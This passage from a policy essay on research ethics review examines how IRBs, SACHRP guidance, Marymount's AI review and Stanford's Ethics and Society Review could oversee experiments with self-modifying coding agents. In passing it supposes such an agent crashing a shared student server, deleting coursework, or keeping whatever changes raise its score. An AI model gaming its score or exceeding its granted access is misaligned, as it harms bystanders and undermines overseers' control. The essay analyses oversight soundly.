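Directness, which the committee called causal proximity, further limits the harms a board considers. In SACHRP's example, a volunteer in an infection study infects a relative, who then has a rare toxic reaction to an unapproved use of a drug. Only the infection is a direct result of the research. Likewise, lost coursework is a direct result of the agent's mistake, but a student's loss of a scholarship months later because of a lower grade is probably too remote.

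The committee counted some harms from publication as direct, such as stigma for a group that a study describes. But in its October document, it expected that most boards would in practice read the long-range clause as excluding group harms from profiling and bias.

SACHRP also wanted boards to rely on other bodies that have the relevant expertise and authority. Hospitals already do this with radiation and infectious agents. *A Review of Clinical Trials Involving Genetically Modified Bacteria* describes how a biosafety committee can advise the IRB on whether a patient might expose other people to the organism and how to dispose of waste. For an agent on a server, the nearest equivalent is the university's IT department, which did most of this work in the ARTEMIS study. The board might only need to confirm that someone in IT has reviewed the agent's permissions and can shut it down. It could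 also ask for a notice on the login page, since SACHRP suggested that boards consider ways of informing non-subjects. SACHRP was most concerned about people who cannot protect themselves because they do not know they are at risk, and a notice would at least let students keep their own copies.

### What force the recommendations have

None of this binds a board. SACHRP could only advise the HHS Secretary, and it no longer exists. Even OHRP's guidance is binding only where it restates the regulations. OHRP (2007) explains that it uses "must" for legal requirements and "should" for suggestions, which an institution may replace with another approach. A board can therefore ignore the students on the server without violating the Common Rule.

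A board that follows the recommendations does not violate the regulations either. SACHRP found nothing in them that forbids boards to review risks to non-subjects, and reported that many already do. A university can also make the advice its own policy, as the committee suggested, and enforce it against its researchers. If a board decides that the server is outside its responsibility, section 46.112 still lets university officials disapprove a study that the board has approved.

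### Doubts about boards as protectors of outsiders

The 2021 workshop excluded harms that come from the knowledge a study produces. Its speakers considered only harms from the conduct of research, and even then disagreed about whether review boards should be the ones to assess them.

Daniel Hausman, a philosopher at Rutgers University, agreed that outsiders deserve protection and that they arguably have at least as strong a claim to it as subjects, since nobody has informed them or asked for their consent. But he saw powerful reasons against using boards to protect them. Boards are overburdened and would handle the same risk differently from one university to the next. Their members might not notice that different principles apply to people who did not volunteer. How to distribute science's risks and benefits is also a question of political philosophy that arises well beyond research on human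 subjects. Hausman suspected that boards would do the job badly, but they already exist and he saw no obvious alternative.

David Resnik, a bioethicist at the National Institutes of Health, worried that if boards stay out, universities' lawyers and risk managers will step in and may protect the institution by stopping important research. Jonathan Kimmelman of McGill University wanted boards to take a narrow role. They would check whether a study puts outsiders at risk and whether a competent body is already managing that risk, and would assess the researchers' own plan only if none is. His proposal resembles what SACHRP recommended six months later. It largely addresses the complaint about "mission creep", the tendency of boards to take on more and more duties, but it does not help much if no competent body exists.

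The speakers also had no agreed standard for how much risk is too much. Holly Fernandez Lynch, of the University of Pennsylvania, described a 2017 proposal to infect healthy volunteers with the Zika virus to speed up work on a vaccine. A group advising the National Institutes of Health thought the volunteers' own risks could be justified with consent and precautions. But nobody knew how long the volunteers could infect sexual partners and, through them, fetuses. The group wanted the risk to outsiders to be near zero, and it also doubted that the trial was valuable enough, so it recommended against going ahead at that time.

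Fernandez Lynch pointed out that "near zero" is stricter than minimal risk, the limit for subjects who take part under a waiver of consent. She also considered the standard in negligence law, which lets people expose others to risk if they behave reasonably. A near-zero standard would probably keep the agent off the student server. A minimal-risk standard would allow occasional short outages, and a reasonableness standard might permit more if the research was valuable and the laboratory had kept good backups.

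In most of the workshop's medical cases, the harm reaches outsiders through a subject, who infects a partner or takes home a radioactive treatment. Researchers can therefore protect outsiders by screening, counseling or isolating volunteers. These methods would not stop an agent from overloading a server, because the ten raters have nothing to do with the overload. The board would instead need to limit the agent's permissions and processing time, which is unfamiliar work for members who mostly review consent forms.

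### Whether boards have the expertise

The Common Rule lets a board invite outside specialists, who may advise but not vote. A board that reviews the agent could therefore call in a security engineer, but that may not be enough. In *IRBs Face Unique Ethics Questions About Big Data Research*, a researcher named Buchanan observes that boards have added expert reviewers for years, but that some still cannot keep up with the legal, ethical and technical questions in big-data projects. A board must also recognize that it needs an engineer, and it may not do so when the protocol describes ten people with wrist sensors.

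Boards do not always weigh risks and benefits as the rule requires. *Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science* cites a study by Lidz and colleagues of 104 protocol reviews at 10 large medical institutions. The boards asked for changes to the consent form in 88% of cases, but half of the reviews did not compare risks with benefits. For studies with more than minimal risk, 21% of the reviews did not address ways to reduce it. These were medical boards reviewing medical research, which they should do best, so a university should not assume that its board will do better with an unfamiliar server.

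Others conclude instead that boards should take on more. *The Need for IRB Leadership to Address the New Ethical Challenges*, a paper on portable brain scanners, recommends that boards also consider a technology's impact on society. For research under the Common Rule, much of that advice conflicts with the long-range clause. Creating a separate body has drawbacks too. Bioethics Today's *Looking Beyond the IRB* warns that new regulators bring poor communication and uneven enforcement. It also notes that there is still no strong evidence that complying with IRBs protects participants.

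On balance, a board that is already reviewing the rater study should ask about the server, because asking takes little effort and the students cannot ask for themselves. The board should leave the technical answer to someone who understands the system.

### When the raters leave

If the laboratory replaced the ten programmers with an automatic test, the study would probably have no human subjects, even if the agent was likely to crash the server. SACHRP's recommendations would then not apply, because they concern boards reviewing human-subjects research. The committee acknowledged a similar gap in studies of data that do not identify anyone, which can harm groups without coming before a board. It could only assign responsibility jointly to sponsors, institutions, investigators and journal editors.

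Its October document on AI did not close the gap, because it only referred readers back to these recommendations. Daniel Nelson, a former director of the human research office at the Environmental Protection Agency, had raised the same difficulty at the workshop. More than half of his examples of research that could affect outsiders were not human-subjects research, and perhaps most of the others would qualify for an exemption. He concluded that many of these studies would not come before a board unless the government revised the Common Rule again.

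## Proposals for reviewing experiments that have no human subjects

People have proposed several ways to review experiments that have no human subjects. The proposals are easier to compare when applied to two examples, the base experiment in its sandbox and the experiment with the agent on the student server, with the ten raters removed.

| Choice | What it would catch | Who would decide | Legal change | Main cost |
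|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the definition | Neither experiment | Researchers and review offices | None | Outsiders bear risks that nobody has to examine |
| Add people at risk to the definition | The server experiment | Review boards | A new joint rule | More cases, and a serious problem with consent |
| Extend the rule under section 46.101(d) | Any class of funded research the agency names | The agency head, then boards | None | Board time, and a new standard to write |
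| Review all AI research at one university | Both, at that university | The university's board | None | An application for every project that uses AI |
| Tie a separate review to grants | Both, if the laboratory applies to a participating funder | A faculty panel advises and the funder decides | None | A page of writing, faculty time and a short delay |
| Review on behalf of the AI system | Both, if the agent might have interests of its own | A new committee | None if voluntary | A committee with no agreed test to apply |

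### Keeping the definition as it is

The narrow definition of human subjects limits boards to questions they know how to answer. A review office can usually tell from a short description whether researchers will obtain information about a living person, but not how likely an agent is to crash a server or what a criminal might later do with the agent.

Review boards are not very consistent even when they only have to assess effects on human subjects. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) cites many studies in which their decisions varied widely. Boards would probably disagree more about harms that are less familiar to them. Critics also complain of bureaucracy and inefficiency, though surveys suggest that people generally still find boards useful and necessary.

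*Response to NSF RFI on CHIPS and Science Act, Section 10343* (2024), from COGR, an association of research institutions, warns that more requirements could discourage scientists from any research that carries risk, and that the brightest may prefer to work only with the private sector, which has fewer rules. This concern is realistic for research on self-modifying agents, because a researcher who moves to a company can run the same experiment outside the Common Rule.

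Keeping the definition leaves experiments unreviewed even when they could break a machine that thousands of people depend on, such as the student server. Defenders of the definition can reply that other rules already protect these people, such as the IT department's conditions for using the server. COGR similarly urged the National Science Foundation (NSF) to list the existing checks before creating another. This reply holds when someone applies the checks, as the IT staff did in the ARTEMIS study, but nobody did so before the Minnesota patches went out.

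For the base experiment, leaving the definition alone costs very little, since a board would find nothing in its approval criteria to apply.

### Widening the definition

Metcalf and Crawford (2016), in *Where are Human Subjects in Big Data Research*, argued early on that research ethics rules fit data science badly because some of the rules' core commitments, such as the line between research and practice, do not carry over cleanly from medicine. Some data scientists had responded to this poor fit by rejecting ethics regulation outright. One of the paper's cases was a 2016 project that used geographical data to identify the pseudonymous artist Banksy. Metcalf and Crawford proposed a research program more than an amendment, calling on scholars to develop a theory of "data subjectivity" that would take account of how data science works and whom it can harm.

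A theory of data subjects, though, would protect only people, including Banksy. It could cover those whose records the present rule treats as public or anonymous, but not the students on the server, because the laboratory holds no data about them.

The agencies could extend oversight to some of these experiments without a new rule. Section 46.102(e)(7), in the text published by HHS, lets them use guidance to change how they interpret "identifiable private information." It also requires them to publish a list of any technologies they conclude generate such information. If they listed language models that can guess who wrote an anonymous post, more projects with stored conversations would need a board's attention.

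Review offices are already working on this part of the definition. Staff from 14 universities and health systems take part in PRIM&R's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML)/ Big Data IRB Collaborative Working Group*, which offers a worksheet for deciding whether reusing data in AI research involves human subjects under the HHS definition. The worksheet may make decisions more consistent, but it does not change the definition.

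To cover the students who use the server, a definition of human subjects has to mention risk, as the Menlo Report's test of "human-harming potential" does. Suppose the agencies added to the definition any living individual whom the research procedures expose to more than minimal risk. If the agent might permanently delete coursework, every student with files on the server would become a human subject. A board could not waive consent, because waivers are only for minimal-risk research and these students would be subjects only because their risk was more than minimal. The laboratory would have to ask several thousand students for consent and keep the agent from accessing the files of anyone who refused.

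To protect bystanders, the agencies would do better to keep the definition of human subjects and add a second category to the rule than to call bystanders subjects. The new category, similar to SACHRP's non-subjects, would have its own trigger for review and its own criteria. A board could then require backups and a login notice without requiring signed consent from thousands of people. Limiting the category to harm during the experiment would answer much of the complaint that boards would end up reviewing all of computer science.

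Even that change would not cover the base experiment, whose risks come from what other people do with the improved agent. To let a board consider those risks, the agencies would also have to repeal the clause directing boards to disregard long-range effects.

These changes would all require a joint rulemaking. The last one took more than five years and did not broaden the definition of a human subject. HHS's current plans point toward fewer reviews.

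An organization can choose to define "human subjects" more broadly than the Common Rule does. According to Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review*, the ethics program at Microsoft Research includes risks to society in its definition. Bernstein and colleagues date the program to 2013 and admire it, but they describe its broad view as rare.

### Powers that agencies already have

Three provisions of the Common Rule give the heads of funding agencies some discretion.

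The final judgment on coverage under section 46.101(c) suits doubtful cases, such as an agent's unplanned email to a stranger. It is a poor basis for covering the base experiment, because that experiment clearly has no human subjects and the judgment must follow the Belmont principles, which concern the treatment of people.

Section 46.101(d) lets an agency head apply "some or all" of the rule's requirements to research "not otherwise covered by this policy". The provision does not mention human subjects, and the rule's definition of research does not require them. Read literally, the provision would let NSF apply the Common Rule to every experiment it funds on self-modifying agents.

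The literal reading of section 46.101(d) is the better one, because the drafters limited section 46.101(a) to research "involving human subjects" and could easily have repeated the phrase in section 46.101(d). But an agency that relied on this reading should expect objections. A university could point out that the whole policy is titled "Protection of Human Subjects". It could also argue that the provision has a more natural use, such as requiring full review of a survey that would otherwise be exempt.

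The words "some or all" let an agency choose which requirements to apply. It could require a laboratory to get a board's approval before starting and to report unexpected problems promptly, but omit consent, which makes no sense without subjects. It would also have to supply a standard for approval, since the usual criteria protect only subjects. For example, it might tell boards to check which outside systems the agent can change, who owns those systems and who can stop the run.

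The Common Rule also makes it easier for an agency head to extend its requirements than to waive them. An agency head who waives them under section 46.101(i) must normally send advance notice to OHRP and publish the reasons. Section 46.101(d), which covers extensions, has no such requirement, although other laws on how agencies make rules might impose one.

Section 46.124, on added conditions, is much narrower. According to the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, an agency head may attach conditions to a project or a class of projects when they are "necessary for the protection of human subjects". A condition on an experiment with no people in it cannot meet that test, nor can a condition that protects only bystanders. In the study with ten raters, an agency could use section 46.124 to shorten the rating sessions, but it would struggle to justify limiting the agent's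 access to the server, because that would protect students who are not subjects.

If agency heads decide which experiments need review, their successors can reverse those decisions. A laboratory with money from both NSF and the Department of Defense might also face two sets of requirements, the kind of confusion the Common Rule was supposed to end. An agency could reduce both problems by requiring review only for a small class of experiments, such as those with agents that can alter systems used by people outside the laboratory. Few researchers would then have reason to oppose the requirement, and other agencies could easily copy it.

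NSF might also be able to review experiments without human subjects by a route that doesn't depend on the Common Rule. In section 10343 of the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, Congress observed that some emerging research has ethical and safety implications that "might be apparent as early as the basic research stage". NSF's *Request for Information on the CHIPS and Science Act Section 10343* (2024) asked how the agency could build such concerns into merit review, in which experts judge grant proposals. Such a requirement could apply to the base experiment as easily as to a study of patients. The request only sought ideas, and NSF has since marked its page about it as archived.

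### Marymount's review of all AI research

Marymount University in Virginia used to follow the usual rule. Its *Is it Research?* told researchers to submit a project if it met the federal definition of research "AND" involved human subjects. The university did not wait for an agency to change this, and the manual it approved on August 15, 2025 removed the second condition for AI.

Marymount University's *IRB Manual Major Changes Summary* (2025) describes a new section, 7.10, that requires review when researchers train AI or machine learning systems or reuse existing data with them. The section also calls for attention to de-identification and harms to groups, and refers researchers to an HHS guidance document.

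The researcher applies the same way as anyone else. The manual allows 15 days for the initial review. The board will not look at an application with serious writing problems, such as an unclear purpose, until the researcher fixes them. Since January 12, 2026, researchers have also needed proof of extra training to submit a new protocol.

The standard for review is less clear than the procedure. Marymount University's *Institutional Review Board* summarizes the federal approval criteria. A board that applied them to the base experiment would have no subjects to protect and no consent form to read. Considering group harms would help a board review a system trained on people's records, but not an agent that practices on programming exercises.

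Marymount expects most AI projects to be exempt, which probably means that someone will look briefly at each one and let it go ahead.

That brief look could still be useful, because a reviewer who reads that the agent has an account on the student server can ask whether the IT department knows. The board may need help evaluating the answer. Marymount University's *IRB Members* for 2023–24 includes specialists in nursing, physical therapy, counseling and history, who should not have to judge on their own whether a sandbox is secure.

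The main objection is that the rule covers far too much. Marymount University's wording, "any research using artificial intelligence", includes a historian's use of a program to transcribe old letters. As more researchers use AI for routine work, the board will see more projects in which the AI affects nobody outside the research team, and it may start to approve everything without reading closely. Prunkl and colleagues warn that an ethics requirement can give people a false sense of security, as would happen if a board approved an agent whose network access nobody had checked.

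The main advantage of the university's broad rule is that it catches researchers who would never have suspected that they needed review. But a university could get most of that benefit by having researchers on every AI project state on a short form whether the system can contact people or change anything outside the laboratory. Only projects with a "yes" would go to a reviewer. Like the broad rule, this would require no change in federal law.

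### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

Stanford created a separate body, the Ethics and Society Review (ESR), instead of expanding its IRB's role. The ESR began in 2020 by reviewing proposals for grants from the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), which funds AI research at the university. The ESR's designers noticed that most AI researchers at Stanford often seek funding even though their work never requires IRB review, so they made ESR review a condition of receiving a grant.

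Bernstein and colleagues describe the procedure:

1. Researchers send an ESR statement with the grant proposal. They describe risks to society as a whole, to groups within it and to the rest of the world. Then they state principles for reducing those risks and explain how their own design applies them.
2. HAI judges the proposals on merit as usual and passes on only those it wants to fund.
3. At least two faculty panelists read each proposal, one from its broad field and one with a different perspective. They write comments and give a score from 1 to 5 for how concerned they are. The researchers see the comments but not the score.
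4. The panel meets to discuss the proposals that worry it most, and decides which researchers have to respond.
5. Those researchers answer in writing or talk to one of the panel's chairs, and they may commit to changes. This can take several rounds.
6. The panel sends HAI a recommendation. HAI makes the final decision and releases the money.

The panel's feedback takes one to two weeks, according to Stanford University. The panel can look at the project again when the researchers submit their annual grant report.

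The designers added the part about principles after researchers named a risk in early statements and then argued that it was unlikely. Researchers also kept writing about risks to their own study participants, which the IRB already handles.

One of the first large grants was for AI tutors in schools. The panel asked whether the work would help schools replace teachers and whose data the tutors would learn from. It was also concerned that a tutor whose score rewarded keeping students engaged might concentrate on those likely to stay anyway and neglect those likely to drop out. The panel approved the proposal after the researchers promised, among other things, to design for classrooms with a teacher present and to work with experts on educational equity. Reviewers could usefully ask what behavior a self-modifying agent's score might reward too, because the agent keeps whatever changes raise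 that score.

### Results of the first year

The panel reviewed 41 proposals in its first year. It required responses from the applicants for all six large grants and for 10 of the 35 smaller "seed" grants, three of which went through more than one round. It eventually supported every proposal.

Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the lead researchers of the 35 seed grants and received replies from 23 projects. All who replied were willing to go through the process again, although 37% of those who had not had to respond to the panel said they would do so only if required. 58% said the process had influenced the design of their project. These figures are rough because there were so few replies, and Stanford gives a 95% confidence interval of 37% to 77% for the 58%.

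The follow-up interviews, with researchers from 15 projects, suggest a more modest effect. Four interviewees could name a specific change they had made. One team was considering reorienting its whole project to make privacy the main research question. Most of the others had changed nothing, or were at an early stage and expected some effect later. Several wanted more help with the hard part, which one medical researcher described as deciding whether the benefits outweigh the harms.

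The panel did find things that researchers had missed. It raised new ethical issues for 26 of the 35 seed proposals.

The evaluation had no comparison group and no earlier measure of the researchers' attitudes. A few had applied partly because they liked the idea of the review. The ESR's designers also evaluated it, though they brought in others to do the interviews. The first year is decent evidence that busy researchers will tolerate such a process and that some will change their plans because of it, but not that the changes prevented any harm, which would be very hard to show.

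### Whether the Stanford review still runs and has spread

The ESR is still in use. Stanford HAI (2024) reported in a letter to NSF that the ESR had covered more than 160 proposals, 250 researchers and $67 million in research funds since 2020. Stanford HAI's *2026 Seed Grants*, which offered about 25 grants of up to $75,000, asked for a one-page ESR statement with each proposal by August 18, 2026, and listed the panel's recommendation among the selection criteria.

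The process has spread, though it is unclear how far. Stanford University (2023) reported that other programs and schools on campus were exploring it and that several unnamed major technology companies were using it as a model. The Stanford Daily adds that the panel has received requests to review projects outside the grant process. In its letter, HAI proposed that NSF do something similar. Applicants already describe how their work could benefit society, and HAI would have them also describe how it could do harm.

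A government funder has already run ethics review on a much larger scale, so NSF would have a precedent. Applicants to Horizon 2020, the European Union's research program from 2014 to 2020, filled in an ethics checklist. *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020* reports that every proposal in line for funding then went through ethics review. Program staff could pre-screen the simple ones, two or more outside experts screened the rest, and serious cases got a deeper assessment.

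### What a panel could do about a self-modifying agent

An Ethics and Society Review (ESR) panel would review the base experiment and, unlike an IRB, would have a standard to apply. The laboratory would have to state in writing that a better coding agent might also be better at breaking into systems, and explain how it would address that risk. By 2024, Stanford's ESR panel had identified misuse as a risk in 61% of HAI's projects and harm from errors or malfunctions in 34%.

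A project to predict which new chemicals are toxic shows how such a review might work. The researchers realized from the examples in the statement's instructions that people could use their tool to design poisons. They promised to publicize its proper uses and monitor how people used it, but the panel wanted more. The researchers consulted federal policymakers, companies and other scientists, decided that the existing guidance was inadequate, and returned to the ESR for help. In response, the ESR developed a framework for addressing misuse in biomedicine. A laboratory that wanted to publish its evolved agent could likewise discuss with the panel whether to release the agent or only the results.

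COGR objects that predicting what an unknown wrongdoer may do with basic research is an "impossible task", and it fears that reviewers would penalize ambitious projects. A British trial described by Prunkl and colleagues gives the objection some support. Nanoscience researchers in the trial had to list the possible environmental, health and social impacts of their proposed work. Few mentioned the environment, and none mentioned future effects on society. Most wrote about smaller matters such as laboratory safety, and some said they had felt "out of their depth".

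But the British trial also supports having a panel. The applicants who went further had brought in specialists from other fields, and the Stanford panelists fill that role for researchers who have not. The ESR asks researchers to plan for the risks that they or the panel can name, not to foresee everything. It supported every proposal in its first year, so its record does not suggest that it punishes ambition.

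Critics could also use that record to make the opposite complaint, that the review is too weak. A team building sensors to detect stress at work did not say how it would stop employers from misusing them once a company sold them. The panel accepted a promise to explain the privacy features in all the team's papers. Conferences can be stricter. When NeurIPS first required authors to discuss the broader impact of their work, in 2020, its ethics advisers considered 13 papers, and the conference rejected four of them. But by then the authors had finished the research. A funder's panel can still change an experiment, so its review may do more good even if it is milder.

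The review takes a moderate amount of work. Researchers write a page, which those interviewed at Stanford did not want shortened, and panelists spend time reviewing it. HAI told NSF that adding one or two people to its existing panels might take less time than setting up a separate process. COGR suggested that NSF require a detailed assessment only in its riskier programs and let other applicants sign a statement that they had considered the risks and found none significant. These two ideas would work well together. A program on self-modifying agents would be an obvious candidate for the detailed assessment.

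The ESR is less useful for the student server. Its panel reviews a project's general design and effects on society, often months before anyone decides which machine the agent will run on. The panel does not inspect permissions, and an annual report is too slow for an agent that can delete files in seconds. A funder could require written agreement from the people who run the server before releasing the money. That would probably protect the students more than any proposal to amend the Common Rule.

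### Review on behalf of the AI system

In a 2019 essay for the magazine *Aeon*, the philosophers John Basl and Eric Schwitzgebel argued that AI systems might come to deserve the sort of protection society gives to laboratory animals, perhaps long before any system resembles a human being. They proposed oversight committees like the ones that review animal research, whose members would include AI designers, experts on consciousness, ethicists and people from outside science. The committees would weigh possible harm to the AI system against the value of the research. Basl and Schwitzgebel expected the committees to find all the AI research of that time acceptable, but wanted them in place before that changed.

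When reviewing the protocol of the base experiment, a committee of this kind, unlike an IRB or an ESR panel, would ask whether the agent can suffer and whether it matters that the laboratory's software creates hundreds of versions and discards many of them. It would not consider the students on the server. The two kinds of review could conflict, since stopping an agent at the first sign of trouble protects people but might harm the agent if it had interests.

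One objection is that the committee would be guessing, because there is no agreed test for whether a program has experiences. Basl and Schwitzgebel could reply that people also disagree about which animals are conscious, and that a committee can handle the uncertainty better than a laboratory with a deadline. However, animal care committees may be a weaker model than they seem, since COGR notes that the current requirements for them do not mandate ethics reviews. Universities could set up AI committees voluntarily, but making them compulsory would take a new law or regulation, because none of the Common Rule's protections are meant to benefit a program.
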